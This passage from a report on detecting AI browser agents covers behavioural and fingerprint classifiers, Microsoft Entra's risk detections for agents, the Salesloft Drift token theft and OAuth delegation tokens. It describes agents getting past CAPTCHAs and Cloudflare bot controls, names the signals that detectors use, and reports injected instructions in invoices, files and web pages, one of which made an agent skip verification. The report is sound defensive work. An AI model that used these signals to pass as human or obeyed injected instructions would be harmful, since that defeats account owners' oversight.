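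The site collected each visitor's browser fingerprint, a combination of browser and machine properties such as fonts, screen resolution and the number of processor cores. It also recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and had it identify the visitor in the remaining 20% as one of the seven agents or as human. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines how often a label is correct with how many of the visits that should get that label do. A perfect classifier scores 1. They also trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

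| Data used | F1, same tasks in training and test | F1, task absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser fingerprints did poorly because they mostly describe the machine. On a Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and the Claude extension all produced the same fingerprint, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had used their own computers, and the researchers warn that people and agents could share fingerprints in practice. If Ana's agent is an extension, its fingerprint will almost certainly match hers, because it works inside her own browser.

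Mouse movement separated the agents from the students most clearly. A student's pointer left a continuous trail across the page, while an agent's pointer jumped straight to whatever it was about to click. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. The Claude extension filled in fields without pressing any keys unless the researchers told it to type, and then it left less than a millisecond between keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys with average gaps of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds. The students typed much more slowly and far less regularly. Scrolling was a weaker clue. Agents moved down the page in jumps, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer on average than the students.

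The drop on unfamiliar tasks is less alarming than it looks because the score also penalises the classifier for confusing one agent with another. The pointer jumps appeared in all three tasks. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) tested unfamiliar tasks in a smaller study with twelve people, three agent set-ups and six conventional bots. Its classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average, or wrong about four times in 100. That would be twice the acceptable rate for Ana's record if every error added an agent's visit to it.

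The perfect score does not rule out a small error rate, because the test set included only about 109 of the students' visits. A classifier that misjudges 2.7% of human visits would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 109 right. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same 56 people supplied all the visits.

Detection speed is another limit. The classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best score with both kinds of data, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a service could use behaviour to sort its records afterwards but might recognize the agent too late to stop a purchase.

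### What working defences caught

Wang and colleagues also tested the agents against the free bot controls of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for other companies. The controls stopped only Manus. Cloudflare probably recognized Manus because it identifies itself, since it is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The controls also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents on the researchers' own machines continued their tasks. FP-Agent's classifier recognized all seven agents, though it had been trained on the same agents on the same website.

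Cloudflare changed its approach in July 2026 when it launched Precursor, which re-evaluates a visitor's behaviour throughout a session, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). The signals include mouse movement, scrolling rhythm, typing cadence and clipboard activity, as Lagonsin reports in *Cloudflare launches Precursor to spot bots in sessions* (2026). These resemble the signals that worked in FP-Agent, so the earlier result is a poor guide to what Cloudflare can detect now.

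Agents also got past other defences in early 2026. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to websites with different protections. OpenClaw and the Claude extension, when running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, got past all the protections, including Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's alternative to it.

The same researchers could nevertheless tell all six agents from human visitors without using behaviour, by combining details of the network connection, the request headers and the browser. The human visits came from only two laptops, so the study cannot show how many other people's browsers share the features that identified the agents. This may explain the apparent conflict with FP-Agent's poor result for browser fingerprints. The study also found that the standard cloud version of Browser Use and the cloud agent Skyvern mostly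 connected through residential addresses, spread over more than 30 networks each, so a network address may reveal less than Ana's example suggests.

### Detectors with no category for agents

Many bot detectors sort visitors into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors classify AI agents. The team, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, trained four detectors on 5,000 samples of human and bot activity. The human samples came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, and the team generated the bot samples artificially. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser for tasks such as filling in forms, logging in and reading pages.

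A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A larger one called SAINT did so for 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for 30.0%. XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, classified none as human. The researchers then retrained with "agent" as a third category and ran three types of detector ten times each, on different divisions of the data. No detector missed an agent or labelled anything else as one.

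The authors blame the two-category scheme for the earlier failures, but their comparison also changed the training data, which included agent sessions only for the three-category detectors. As the authors acknowledge, a two-category detector would also have caught the agents if its training data had included them as bots. It could not, however, have told them from other bots. The real advantage of a third category is that it can help a service admit Ana's agent and refuse a password-guessing script.

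The authors also call XGBoost's success brittle, because it depended on the fact that scroll and mouse events happened to be missing from the agent sessions. The three-category detectors relied on much the same missing events.

### A signal from the automation software

The gaps come from Playwright, the software through which Claude controlled the browser. When a person uses a mouse, the browser receives many small movements before each click, and a wheel or trackpad adds its own measurements. Playwright issues the click by command, so most of this data is never produced. Its clicks also all last almost exactly the same time. With three categories, the rate of mouse events and the variation in click length were enough to find every agent session.

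The researchers expected an agent to pause while the model chose its next steps and then carry them out in a burst, so they designed four measurements to capture that rhythm. The detectors still caught every agent without these measurements. They also still worked when the researchers made the agent's pointer follow recorded human movements. The detectors were recognizing the software that operated the browser, regardless of what was directing it.

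An ordinary script can also use Playwright, and it might leave the same gaps as an agent. The experiment cannot show whether the detectors could tell the two apart, because the bots in the study were simulations.

An agent's behaviour does give some indication of which model it uses. For *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models do research and shopping tasks through the same control software. A classifier could often identify the model from the agent's actions and timing, with an F1 score of 0.96 for the easiest model to recognize. When the classifier was trained on data from one control program and tested on another, it did little better than guessing. Training it on data from both raised the average F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A service that wants to identify the model would therefore need training examples from each control program it expects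 to encounter.

The Munich team tested only Claude, and only through Playwright. The people in its human data were solving CAPTCHAs, which took a mouse but no typing or scrolling, while the agents filled in forms and read long pages. The detectors might therefore have learned to distinguish the tasks rather than the visitors. The researchers removed every measurement tied to the task, such as typing speed, and still detected all the agents. But the detectors could also have relied on differences in recording, because the human sessions came from an existing data set and the team recorded the agent sessions itself.

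In FP-Agent, students and agents did the same tasks on the same site, and the agents' mouse trail was still missing. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also gave people and six agents the same instructions. Its classifier used network and behavioural data together to separate people, agents and conventional web crawlers without error. The basic difference between a person using a mouse and a program issuing clicks is therefore well supported, at least for the agents of early 2026.

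### Programs that behave exactly like agents

Telling an agent from another program is harder. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connecting to a service unrelated to AI. They study the case of an employer who wants to find unapproved agents on Windows laptops and can see more than a website can, including which programs are running and which servers they contact.

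Their argument describes a running program p by two sets of observations:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the behaviour of program p, such as which other programs it starts and when it opens connections. Its identity, ι(p), consists of the names of the software and of the remote services it uses. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only β must classify them the same way. If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

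For example, one script contacts a language model every five seconds and sends a command each time. A second script contacts a public index of software packages on the same schedule and sends the same commands. Canale and Soulis call their logical point trivial, but its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs behave almost exactly like agents.

They tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were exact twins of agents, and five were everyday programming jobs. Two simple behavioural rules flagged programs that had an encrypted web connection and had also started a command shell. One rule covered all programs, and the other covered only interpreters and similar programs, such as Python. Their program, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. The table shows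 how many agents and harmless workloads each method flagged in most of five runs with ordinary user rights.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both rules necessarily flagged all three twins. They also flagged a routine software package installation, which downloads files and runs commands much as an agent does.

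Agent Detector's perfect result overstates its accuracy, because the authors had corrected the program after seeing its earlier mistakes on the same tests. It also found two of the agents in only three of five runs. The tests included too few cases to rank the methods with statistical confidence. In normal use the program scans once an hour, but it could recognize connections to some AI providers for at most five minutes after they opened. An agent that connected only occasionally showed up in 15 of 40 scans.

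The twin argument is compatible with the near-perfect scores in the browser studies, because a person at a keyboard is not an agent's twin. The paper that makes the argument acknowledges that it tested crude rules, and that finer measurements, such as the delay between the end of a model's reply and the next command, might separate real agents from real automation.

The more serious difficulty for a web service is that it cannot use Agent Detector's solution. An agent's exchange with its model runs between the agent's machine and the AI company, so the service that holds Ana's account cannot check whether it took place.

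### Requests with no mouse or keyboard

The methods that worked in the browser studies all depend on a web page that can record what happens on it. An agent that calls an API loads no page, so it moves no pointer and fills in no text fields. Xu and Li list what a service can observe through each way of using the web, and API clients reveal the least because the service sees only their requests.

Clients that behave identically are a practical problem for APIs. Suppose Ana gives one access token to an agent that files her documents and another to a script that backs them up. Both may read the same files at the same hour and in the same order. The service would still need to tell them apart, because a sentence hidden in a document could redirect the agent but not the script.

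Xu and Li propose that the service send a short report of invented facts and a question about them, which would be easy for a language model and hard for a simple program. Eight models answered 96.5% of these challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the fragments of words that models process and AI companies charge for). Such a challenge could separate Ana's agent from her backup script, but a correct answer shows only that some language model took part. The challenge would also add cost and delay to honest work, and an agent with the same success rate would fail about one in 28.

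### New tools, shared sessions and unusual users

A detector that recognizes automation software will work only as long as the software behaves the same way. A developer who improves the way an agent types or scrolls may remove a signal without meaning to hide the agent. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed several times during the FP-Agent study, probably because OpenAI was updating the product. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to miss agents that control the computer through its operating system instead of the browser's automation interface. Some developers will also make agents imitate people on purpose, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. A service would have to keep collecting examples of new agents and retraining its detector.

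Shared sessions are a problem even if the tools stay the same. In FP-Agent and the Munich study, each visit was made entirely by a person or entirely by an agent. In a shared session, Ana may type a search herself, let her browser extension compare the results and then take over to pay. To keep separate baselines for Ana and the extension, the service would have to attribute each action to one of them from only seconds of evidence. FP-Agent's classifier needed about a minute of evidence to classify a whole visit.

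Some people also browse in ways that resemble an agent's. Someone who uses a screen reader may move through a page entirely by keyboard and leave no mouse trail. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, and a password manager can fill in a whole password. Kang and colleagues note that one of their agents, AutoGen, reads pages through the accessibility tree, a structured description of a page's buttons, links and headings. Browsers provide that description for screen readers.

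The people in these studies may not represent disabled users. Wang and colleagues accept that undergraduates represent a narrow part of the population. The Munich data came from people solving visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse, a task that blind people generally cannot do. An error rate measured on such groups could greatly understate the error rate for disabled users. If the service blocked anyone labelled an agent, it would lock some disabled users out of their own accounts for using the tools they need.

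### Whether the user authorized the agent

If a service overcame these difficulties and always knew when an agent was operating an account, that knowledge would be useful for accounts whose owners had never used an agent. When an agent first appeared on such an account, the service could tell the owner and ask whether they had set it up. This would be better than asking for a code, because the owner would know what they were being asked to approve.

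When an account already has an agent, labelling activity as an agent's or a person's is much less useful for deciding whether it is authorized. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent normally does what its user asked, so an employer needs to know whether it has authorized the tool. That depends on the tool's identity and the employer's policy, neither of which can be determined from behaviour.

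A detector reports, correctly, that the Claude extension is using Ana's account. The extension may be doing what Ana asked, following an instruction hidden in an invoice, or running in the browser of a thief who has copied Ana's session cookie. The pointer jumps to the button in the same way in all three cases, because the same software is moving it. FP-Agent's classifier can identify the product, and the classifier built by Lugoloobi and colleagues can often identify the model, but neither can identify who gave the agent its task.

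The service cannot use the session cookie to tell the three cases apart either, because the cookie is valid in all of them. It would need to know which agent Ana had authorised and what she had authorised it to do, in a form that it could check when the request arrived.

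## Giving each agent a behavioural baseline of its own

If Ana's agent has a credential of its own, the service can tell its requests from hers and keep a separate history for each. With Ana's 100 logins in one history and the agent's 100 cloud logins in the other, the same formula gives these scores:

| Login from | With Ana's credential | With the agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| home provider | 0.056 | 5 |
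| cloud provider | 2 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 1, Ana and her agent can both log in from their usual networks without a check. A thief who has Ana's password and rents a machine from the agent's cloud provider scores 2 and faces a check, whereas the same thief scored 0.04 against the mixed history.

Separate baselines also make activity limits useful again. The alert on customer records now triggers at 30 records above each party's daily average, which is 70 for Ana and 430 for the agent, instead of at about 760 for the two combined. An intruder who copies 700 records in a day triggers an alert using either credential.

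The agent's own credential is less well protected. A thief who steals it and rents a machine from the same cloud provider scores 0.02, the same as the agent, so only the thief's later activity could raise suspicion.

Giving each agent its own baseline requires a label that is hard to fake. A client name is unsuitable because a thief could copy it and receive the agent's low anomaly score. The system also needs the label before it can build the baseline, because it cannot reliably infer the label from behaviour. Canale and Soulis add that identity is not enough, because a connection to an AI provider shows that a program communicates with a model but not that it acts on anything.

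Companies already do something similar for conventional automation. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attributes about 31% of its false alarms to automated pipelines that release software, because they call APIs far faster than any individual user. Scoring pipelines separately and using advance notice of travel and maintenance together cut the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. Pipelines accounted for about 2.1 percentage points of the original rate, so separate scoring explains at most that much of the 2.6-point fall.

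### Microsoft's detections for agents

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing identities and logins in organizations. Its ID Protection feature builds a baseline for each agent registered with an Entra identity and watches for departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections:

| Detection | Trigger | Uses the agent's own history? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach resources it does not usually access | yes |
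| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | yes |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach a resource it has no permission for | no |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers at risk | no |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | no |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | no |

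Only two of the six detections use a baseline for the agent, and both are coarse. As Microsoft describes them, neither would respond if an invoice tricked Ana's agent into changing a supplier's bank details. The agent would still be using its familiar accounting service, and it would not need to sign in again while it kept using the same token, however many requests it made.

The detection for risky users also ties the agent's score to its owner's. If Microsoft wrongly flags Ana's account because she is travelling, her agent's score may rise too.

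All six detections run offline, so Microsoft calculates them after the sign-in. Microsoft says offline detections in general can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports. For human users, some checks run in real time, including the one for unfamiliar sign-in properties, so the service can require more proof before letting anyone in.

A late alarm allows more harm when the account belongs to an agent. At five calls a second, an agent makes 18,000 calls in an hour and could make 864,000 in 48 hours. Some damage, such as a deleted file, may be reversible, but the service cannot recall data that an intruder has already copied.

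Microsoft warns that Entra can record an agent as high risk and keep issuing tokens to it unless an administrator has set up a policy to block risky agents. According to Microsoft's instructions, such a policy applies where Entra issues the token to the agent itself. An agent that works through Ana's session cookie never receives such a token, so the policy does not apply to it.

Microsoft also claims that blocking risky agents leaves legitimate agents unaffected. That can't always be true, because its report of risky agents has an option for marking false positives. PowerDMARC, an email security vendor, points out that a false positive blocks a legitimate agent and can break a working process. Microsoft's description of the six detections gives no error rates.

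Other vendors are taking a similar approach. Microsoft is extending Purview, its product for spotting risky insiders, with a risk score for agents. Radiant Logic, which sells identity software, says its platform monitors each agent in real time and continuously recalculates its risk, according to MSSP Alert. These feature descriptions don't measure how many attacks the products catch, so for that we have to turn to research systems.

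### Whether agents are easier to model than people

An agent that does one job should be easier to model than an employee who travels, changes phones and works late before a deadline. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that agents are more predictable than people in some respects because they follow programmed objectives and constraints. They concede that agents may also evade detection in more sophisticated ways, and that a compromised agent is hard to tell from one that has legitimately adapted.

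*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents with narrow jobs and fixed workflows, which is a favourable case for a baseline. One directed patients to hospital departments and the other filed purchase requests. Even these agents did not always act in the same order. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the first agent might consult orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse. A baseline of memorized sequences would treat one of these harmless orders as suspicious.

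TraceAegis sorts the agent's tools into levels, based on past normal runs. The agent may use tools on the same level in any order, but it must work through the levels in sequence. The system then breaks the past runs into short units and derives conditions for each, such as which symptoms justify consulting which department. It checks first that a new run follows a permitted order, and then that its content makes sense. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

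The data set contained 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3 for analysis, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the hospital agent's abnormal runs and 93.3% of the purchasing agent's. The published figures for the hospital agent imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs. That is a good laboratory result, but if only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real. Without the levels, accuracy on the hospital agent fell from 96.5% to 70.8%.

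The researchers also tried the system on a company's production agent, which looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Testers playing the attacker planted hidden instructions in a file that the agent would read. One attack made the agent write its report before it finished verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such crafted anomalies. This supports the claim about narrow tasks, at least for attacks that disturb the workflow.

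Many agents don't last long enough to have a history, because a developer may start one for a single job and delete it minutes later. The service could pool the histories of agents built for the same purpose, much as Ghantasala and colleagues compared employees with their peers. The pool would give a new agent a baseline at once, but it would hide differences between customers. For example, deleting 500 files may be routine for one customer's filing agent but disastrous for another's.

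An agent's developer can also replace its model overnight. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that models differ in their actions and timing, so an honest agent might look like a different party after an update. This inference is indirect, because they compared different models rather than successive versions of one agent. If thousands of agents changed in the same way on the same day, a service could reasonably suspect an update, but a malicious update would look much the same. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests using the agent's goal to distinguish legitimate adaptation from suspicious shifts, which requires the service to know that goal.

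### Unfamiliar tasks and ordinary-looking tool calls

The claim is hardest to support for general assistants. Ana may ask hers to compare insurance policies on Monday and reorganize her photographs on Tuesday, so a new kind of activity is not a sign that something is wrong.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows how much a new task can matter. Its experiment used records of agents working through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main data set held 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Some detectors received only metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the answers were, while others also received the content of the calls and answers.

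The table shows how often a detector ranked an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one. Chance would give 50%.

| What the detector saw | Tasks could also appear in training | Tasks absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 89.8% | 64.0% |
| Content | 99.2% | 89.1% |

The metadata detector had mostly learned which tools belong to which task. On new tasks it did little better than guessing, because the attacks usually changed the content of the calls but not their pattern. This is a problem for a baseline built from call counts and timing, which are often the only data a service's operators want to keep. A detector that reads content works better but has to inspect users' documents and messages.

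The best content detector reached 97.5% on new tasks. At its standard setting, it caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the normal ones. Its advantage may partly reflect the data, since all the attacks targeted one model and the normal sessions came from eight. On another collection, with 2,084 different tools and mostly very short sessions, no detector ranked an attacked session above a normal one more than 78.4% of the time.

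Small changes were especially hard to detect. One neural network caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both the calls and the answers, but only 36.8% of those that altered the calls alone, for instance by substituting one file path for another. The change to the supplier's bank details in Ana's accounts would be this kind of attack.

These detectors were trained on labelled attacks, so they had more information than a baseline built only from an agent's normal history would have. They also evaluate a session after it ends, which Zavrak says suits audits and investigations but not blocking an action as it happens.

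Results from working systems are scarcer. *ADR* (2026) describes agent monitoring inside a company, where analysts reviewed the sessions that the system escalated. They judged 34% to be true positives, 17% to be correct but harmless (mostly the company's own security testers), and 49% to be false positives. The false positives came largely from complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large body of code. About half the alarms were correct, far more than the few per cent usual for rare attacks, probably because the most frequent true finding was exposed credentials, a relatively common problem. The percentages don't cover attacks that the system never escalated.

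### Baselines for other non-human accounts

Services and scheduled jobs had their own accounts long before AI agents did, and their behaviour is usually more repetitive. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 logged events a day. The detectors built a baseline for each person, device, service, job and container (an isolated package of running software) during a 12-hour learning period. Canale then measured how many attacks each detector found while raising at most ten false alarms a day.

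Detectors that raised an alarm on any one anomaly found many attacks, but they also raised hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day. Combining weak signals about the same identity, and giving less weight to alarms that go off often, found 49% of the attacks within the limit. Also linking related identities raised the share found from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several systems.

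More detailed baselines helped detect bulk theft. The systems missed thefts that showed up only as unusual volume in one log until Canale added a baseline for each identity, database table and hour of the day. They then detected 29 of 39. The equivalent for Ana's agent would be a baseline for how many supplier records it reads at 3 am, rather than just how many requests it makes in a day.

The simulation gave the detectors complete logs and reliable links between identities, which real companies seldom have. On real login records from Los Alamos, the same detectors found red-team activity within the limit only once. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan and Brautbar, 2026) uses real Amazon cloud logs and a model that adapts to changes without periodic retraining. The evaluation covered only the events the model flagged, so the number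 of attacks it missed is unknown.

### Responding to an alarm

An agent cannot answer a step-up check because it has no phone or fingerprint. Microsoft Tech Community explains that Entra's access policies for agents can therefore only allow or block the issue of a token. Microsoft notes that requiring an approved device instead would block an agent running directly in the cloud, because it has no device to check, and there would be no way to resolve the block.

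The service can ask the user instead, naming the action: "Your agent wants to change the bank details of this supplier." Ana can then compare the action with what she asked for, if she is awake and knows the supplier.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of an agent's calls, and each flag sends Ana an approval request. At five calls a second, she would receive a request every 20 seconds and would soon approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. If the detector judged whole jobs instead, with the false-alarm rate implied by the hospital test, an agent that did 30 jobs a day would interrupt her about once a day. That is tolerable, but the detector could not flag a job until it was finished.

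South suggests that organizations reduce the number of requests by replacing some individual approvals with central policies. South also acknowledges that granting broad permission in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs.

A service can limit the damage without asking anyone. It can narrow the agent's scope, the list of actions or data that its token permits, so that the agent can still read invoices but not edit suppliers. It can also slow the agent down. If an alarm comes an hour late, an agent limited to one call a minute will have made 60 calls, compared with 18,000 at five a second. Both measures let harmless work continue, so they suit alarms that may be false. But slowing the agent does little good if a single call can export a whole database.

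For a serious alarm, the service can revoke access altogether. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* distinguishes between disabling one agent, which leaves the others running, and blocking tokens for a whole category of agents. A block on new tokens may leave an existing one working until it expires. Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation can interrupt an agent's session when its risk changes, according to HubSite 365's video summary *Microsoft Entra*. It can't react until that change is detected.

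An agent may hold tokens for many services, and the company that notices a problem may not control all of them. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives companies a standard way to exchange security notices. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific messages, including one reporting that a session has been revoked. If Ana's email provider discovered that someone had hijacked her agent, it could notify her accounting service within seconds. Both companies would have to support the standards and agree on which agent the message concerned, and the recipient would still decide how to respond.

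An administrator's response to a false alarm also affects the baseline. In Entra, choosing "confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity in future, while "dismiss risk" clears only the current alarm. If an administrator hastily confirms an intruder's activity as safe, the system is less likely to flag the next similar intrusion.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held them to connect the agent to each client's account at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attackers ran their own programs with the tokens, so they did not need to manipulate Drift's model.

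Cloudflare, one of the victims, traced the first login with the stolen credential to 22:14 on August 12 (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder immediately listed the kinds of data in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next two days, the intruder counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up the limits on API use. On August 17, the intruder started a bulk export from a new address and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

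With a separate baseline for Drift, defenders could have noticed many signs of the attack. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists connections from two cloud providers and from Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Some of the attackers' programs identified themselves as Python scripts, and one as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, so counting every user and exporting the support cases were probably far outside Drift's normal activity there. The cloud addresses are weaker evidence, since an integration may run in the same cloud.

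A slow detector can still stop an intruder who spends days exploring before stealing data, if it reacts to the exploration and not only to the theft. An alarm about the bulk export would have given Cloudflare about three minutes to respond, while an alarm about the first login would have given it four and a half days. Even if the login alarm had taken 48 hours to arrive, Cloudflare would have had about two and a half days left to revoke the token.

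Nobody has shown that a baseline would have raised that early alarm, or that an analyst would have acted on it. Salesforce's logs already attributed the activity to a separate Drift user, but that helps only if someone collects and monitors the logs. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23, six days after the export, and notes that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be difficult to capture.

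A baseline at Salesforce could not have caught the original theft. Attackers were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens there, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. A baseline would also have missed an intruder who connected through Drift's usual network and made only Drift's usual queries, because each request would have looked normal. It would still have offered some protection, since such an intruder would have had to steal data more slowly.

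On August 20, at least twelve days after the attacks began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. This ended the attackers' access but also cut off every legitimate Drift connection. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft, in its notice that day, asked customers to reconnect the two applications but did not tell them that the tokens had been stolen. The delay mattered because the support cases contained credentials for other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them, and saw no sign of misuse.

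Cloudflare recommends better monitoring for large exports and unfamiliar locations, but also measures that need no behavioural history. A company can give each integration only the access its job requires and accept its token only from approved addresses. For an integration as narrow as a website chatbot, a fixed rule against exporting support cases would have stopped the theft without a behavioural baseline.

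## Delegated authorization: tokens that name both the person and the agent

The tokens that attackers took from Salesloft identified Drift but no person it was acting for. When an agent uses a person's session cookie, the cookie identifies only the person. To keep separate baselines for Ana and her agent, and to limit what the agent does in her name, a service needs a credential that identifies both.

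Most proposals for such a credential build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the consent screens users see when an application requests access to their calendar. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. An authorization server, which the service runs or trusts, asks the user for consent and issues an access token. The application sends this token with each request.

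### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 8693, gives the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. When party A impersonates party B, A receives B's rights within some defined context and "is indistinguishable from B in that context". With delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token's recipient can see that A is acting for B.

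Delegation and impersonation tokens differ in whom they identify, not in how much they let the agent do. An authorization server can restrict an impersonation token to reading invoices, or to a single use, but the token will still identify only Ana to the accounting service. The authorization server may have a record that an agent holds the token, but it isn't required to share that with the service.

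Suppose Ana's agent needs to read her invoices and edit her supplier records. Either token below would permit this. Both are JSON Web Tokens, which are sets of named fields called claims. The issuer signs them so that the service can detect any change.

Impersonation:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "accounting-service",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.write",
  "sub": "ana"
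}
```

Delegation:

```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "accounting-service",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.write",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "filing-agent" }
}
```

The first four claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time in seconds since 1970, and the permissions. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the user whose authority the token carries, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent using it. The agent cannot pass for Ana by deleting "act", because the signature would no longer match.

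### How the agent obtains the token

The second token requires proof of two identities:

1. Ana signs in at the authorization server and approves the agent's access. The agent receives a token about Ana, the subject token. It can include a "may_act" claim, which names the agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The agent uses its own credential to obtain a token about itself, the actor token.
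3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server, along with the name of the accounting service and the permissions it wants.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether "may_act" and its own policy allow this agent to act for Ana.
5. The server copies Ana's identifier into "sub" and the agent's into "act", signs the new token and returns it.

If the agent leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when the agent supplies one, the server decides whether the new token will name both the user and the agent. A company can therefore fully support RFC 8693 and still issue tokens that don't identify its agents to the services they use.

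The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If Ana cancels the token she gave the agent, the delegation token may keep working until it expires, which takes an hour in the standard's example. An authorization server can cancel the delegation token too, but the standard doesn't require it to.

### What an anomaly detector gains

With the impersonation token, a service can only record the agent's requests under Ana, so the two sets of habits mix as before. With the delegation token, it can record them under the pair (Ana, filing agent). The service can then replace p(x | account), the denominator of the risk formula, with p(x | Ana, no agent) for Ana's own requests and p(x | Ana, filing agent) for the agent's. As shown earlier, separating these histories raised the score of a thief with Ana's password from 0.04 to 2.

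The service can also group requests by agent across accounts. Suppose an attacker publishes a poisoned web page that makes one popular agent change a supplier's bank details for each of 400 customers within an hour. Each account shows a single change, which may look unremarkable, but grouping the requests by "act" reveals a sudden surge from one agent.

If a token names an agent that is new to Ana's account, the service can ask her whether she set up that agent. It doesn't have to guess from mouse movements that an agent is present first.

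These gains depend on how developers assign identifiers. If a company gives all its agents one identifier, Ana's bookkeeping agent and her travel agent share a history. If it creates a new identifier for every task, no agent builds up a history. Anyone who steals the delegation token also inherits the agent's good record, unless the service makes the sender prove possession of a secret key. And if Ana lets the agent keep her session cookie, the service will still attribute to her any request the agent makes with it.

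### Ways to name the agent

RFC 8693 predates today's agents, and newer proposals differ in where they record the agent and who vouches for it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed three linked tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token that a login provider issues about the user. The second gives the agent's identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

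The user signs the delegation token, so a service does not have to rely on the authorization server alone for evidence of consent. Ordinary users would probably need a program to hold their signing key, and that program would also need protection.

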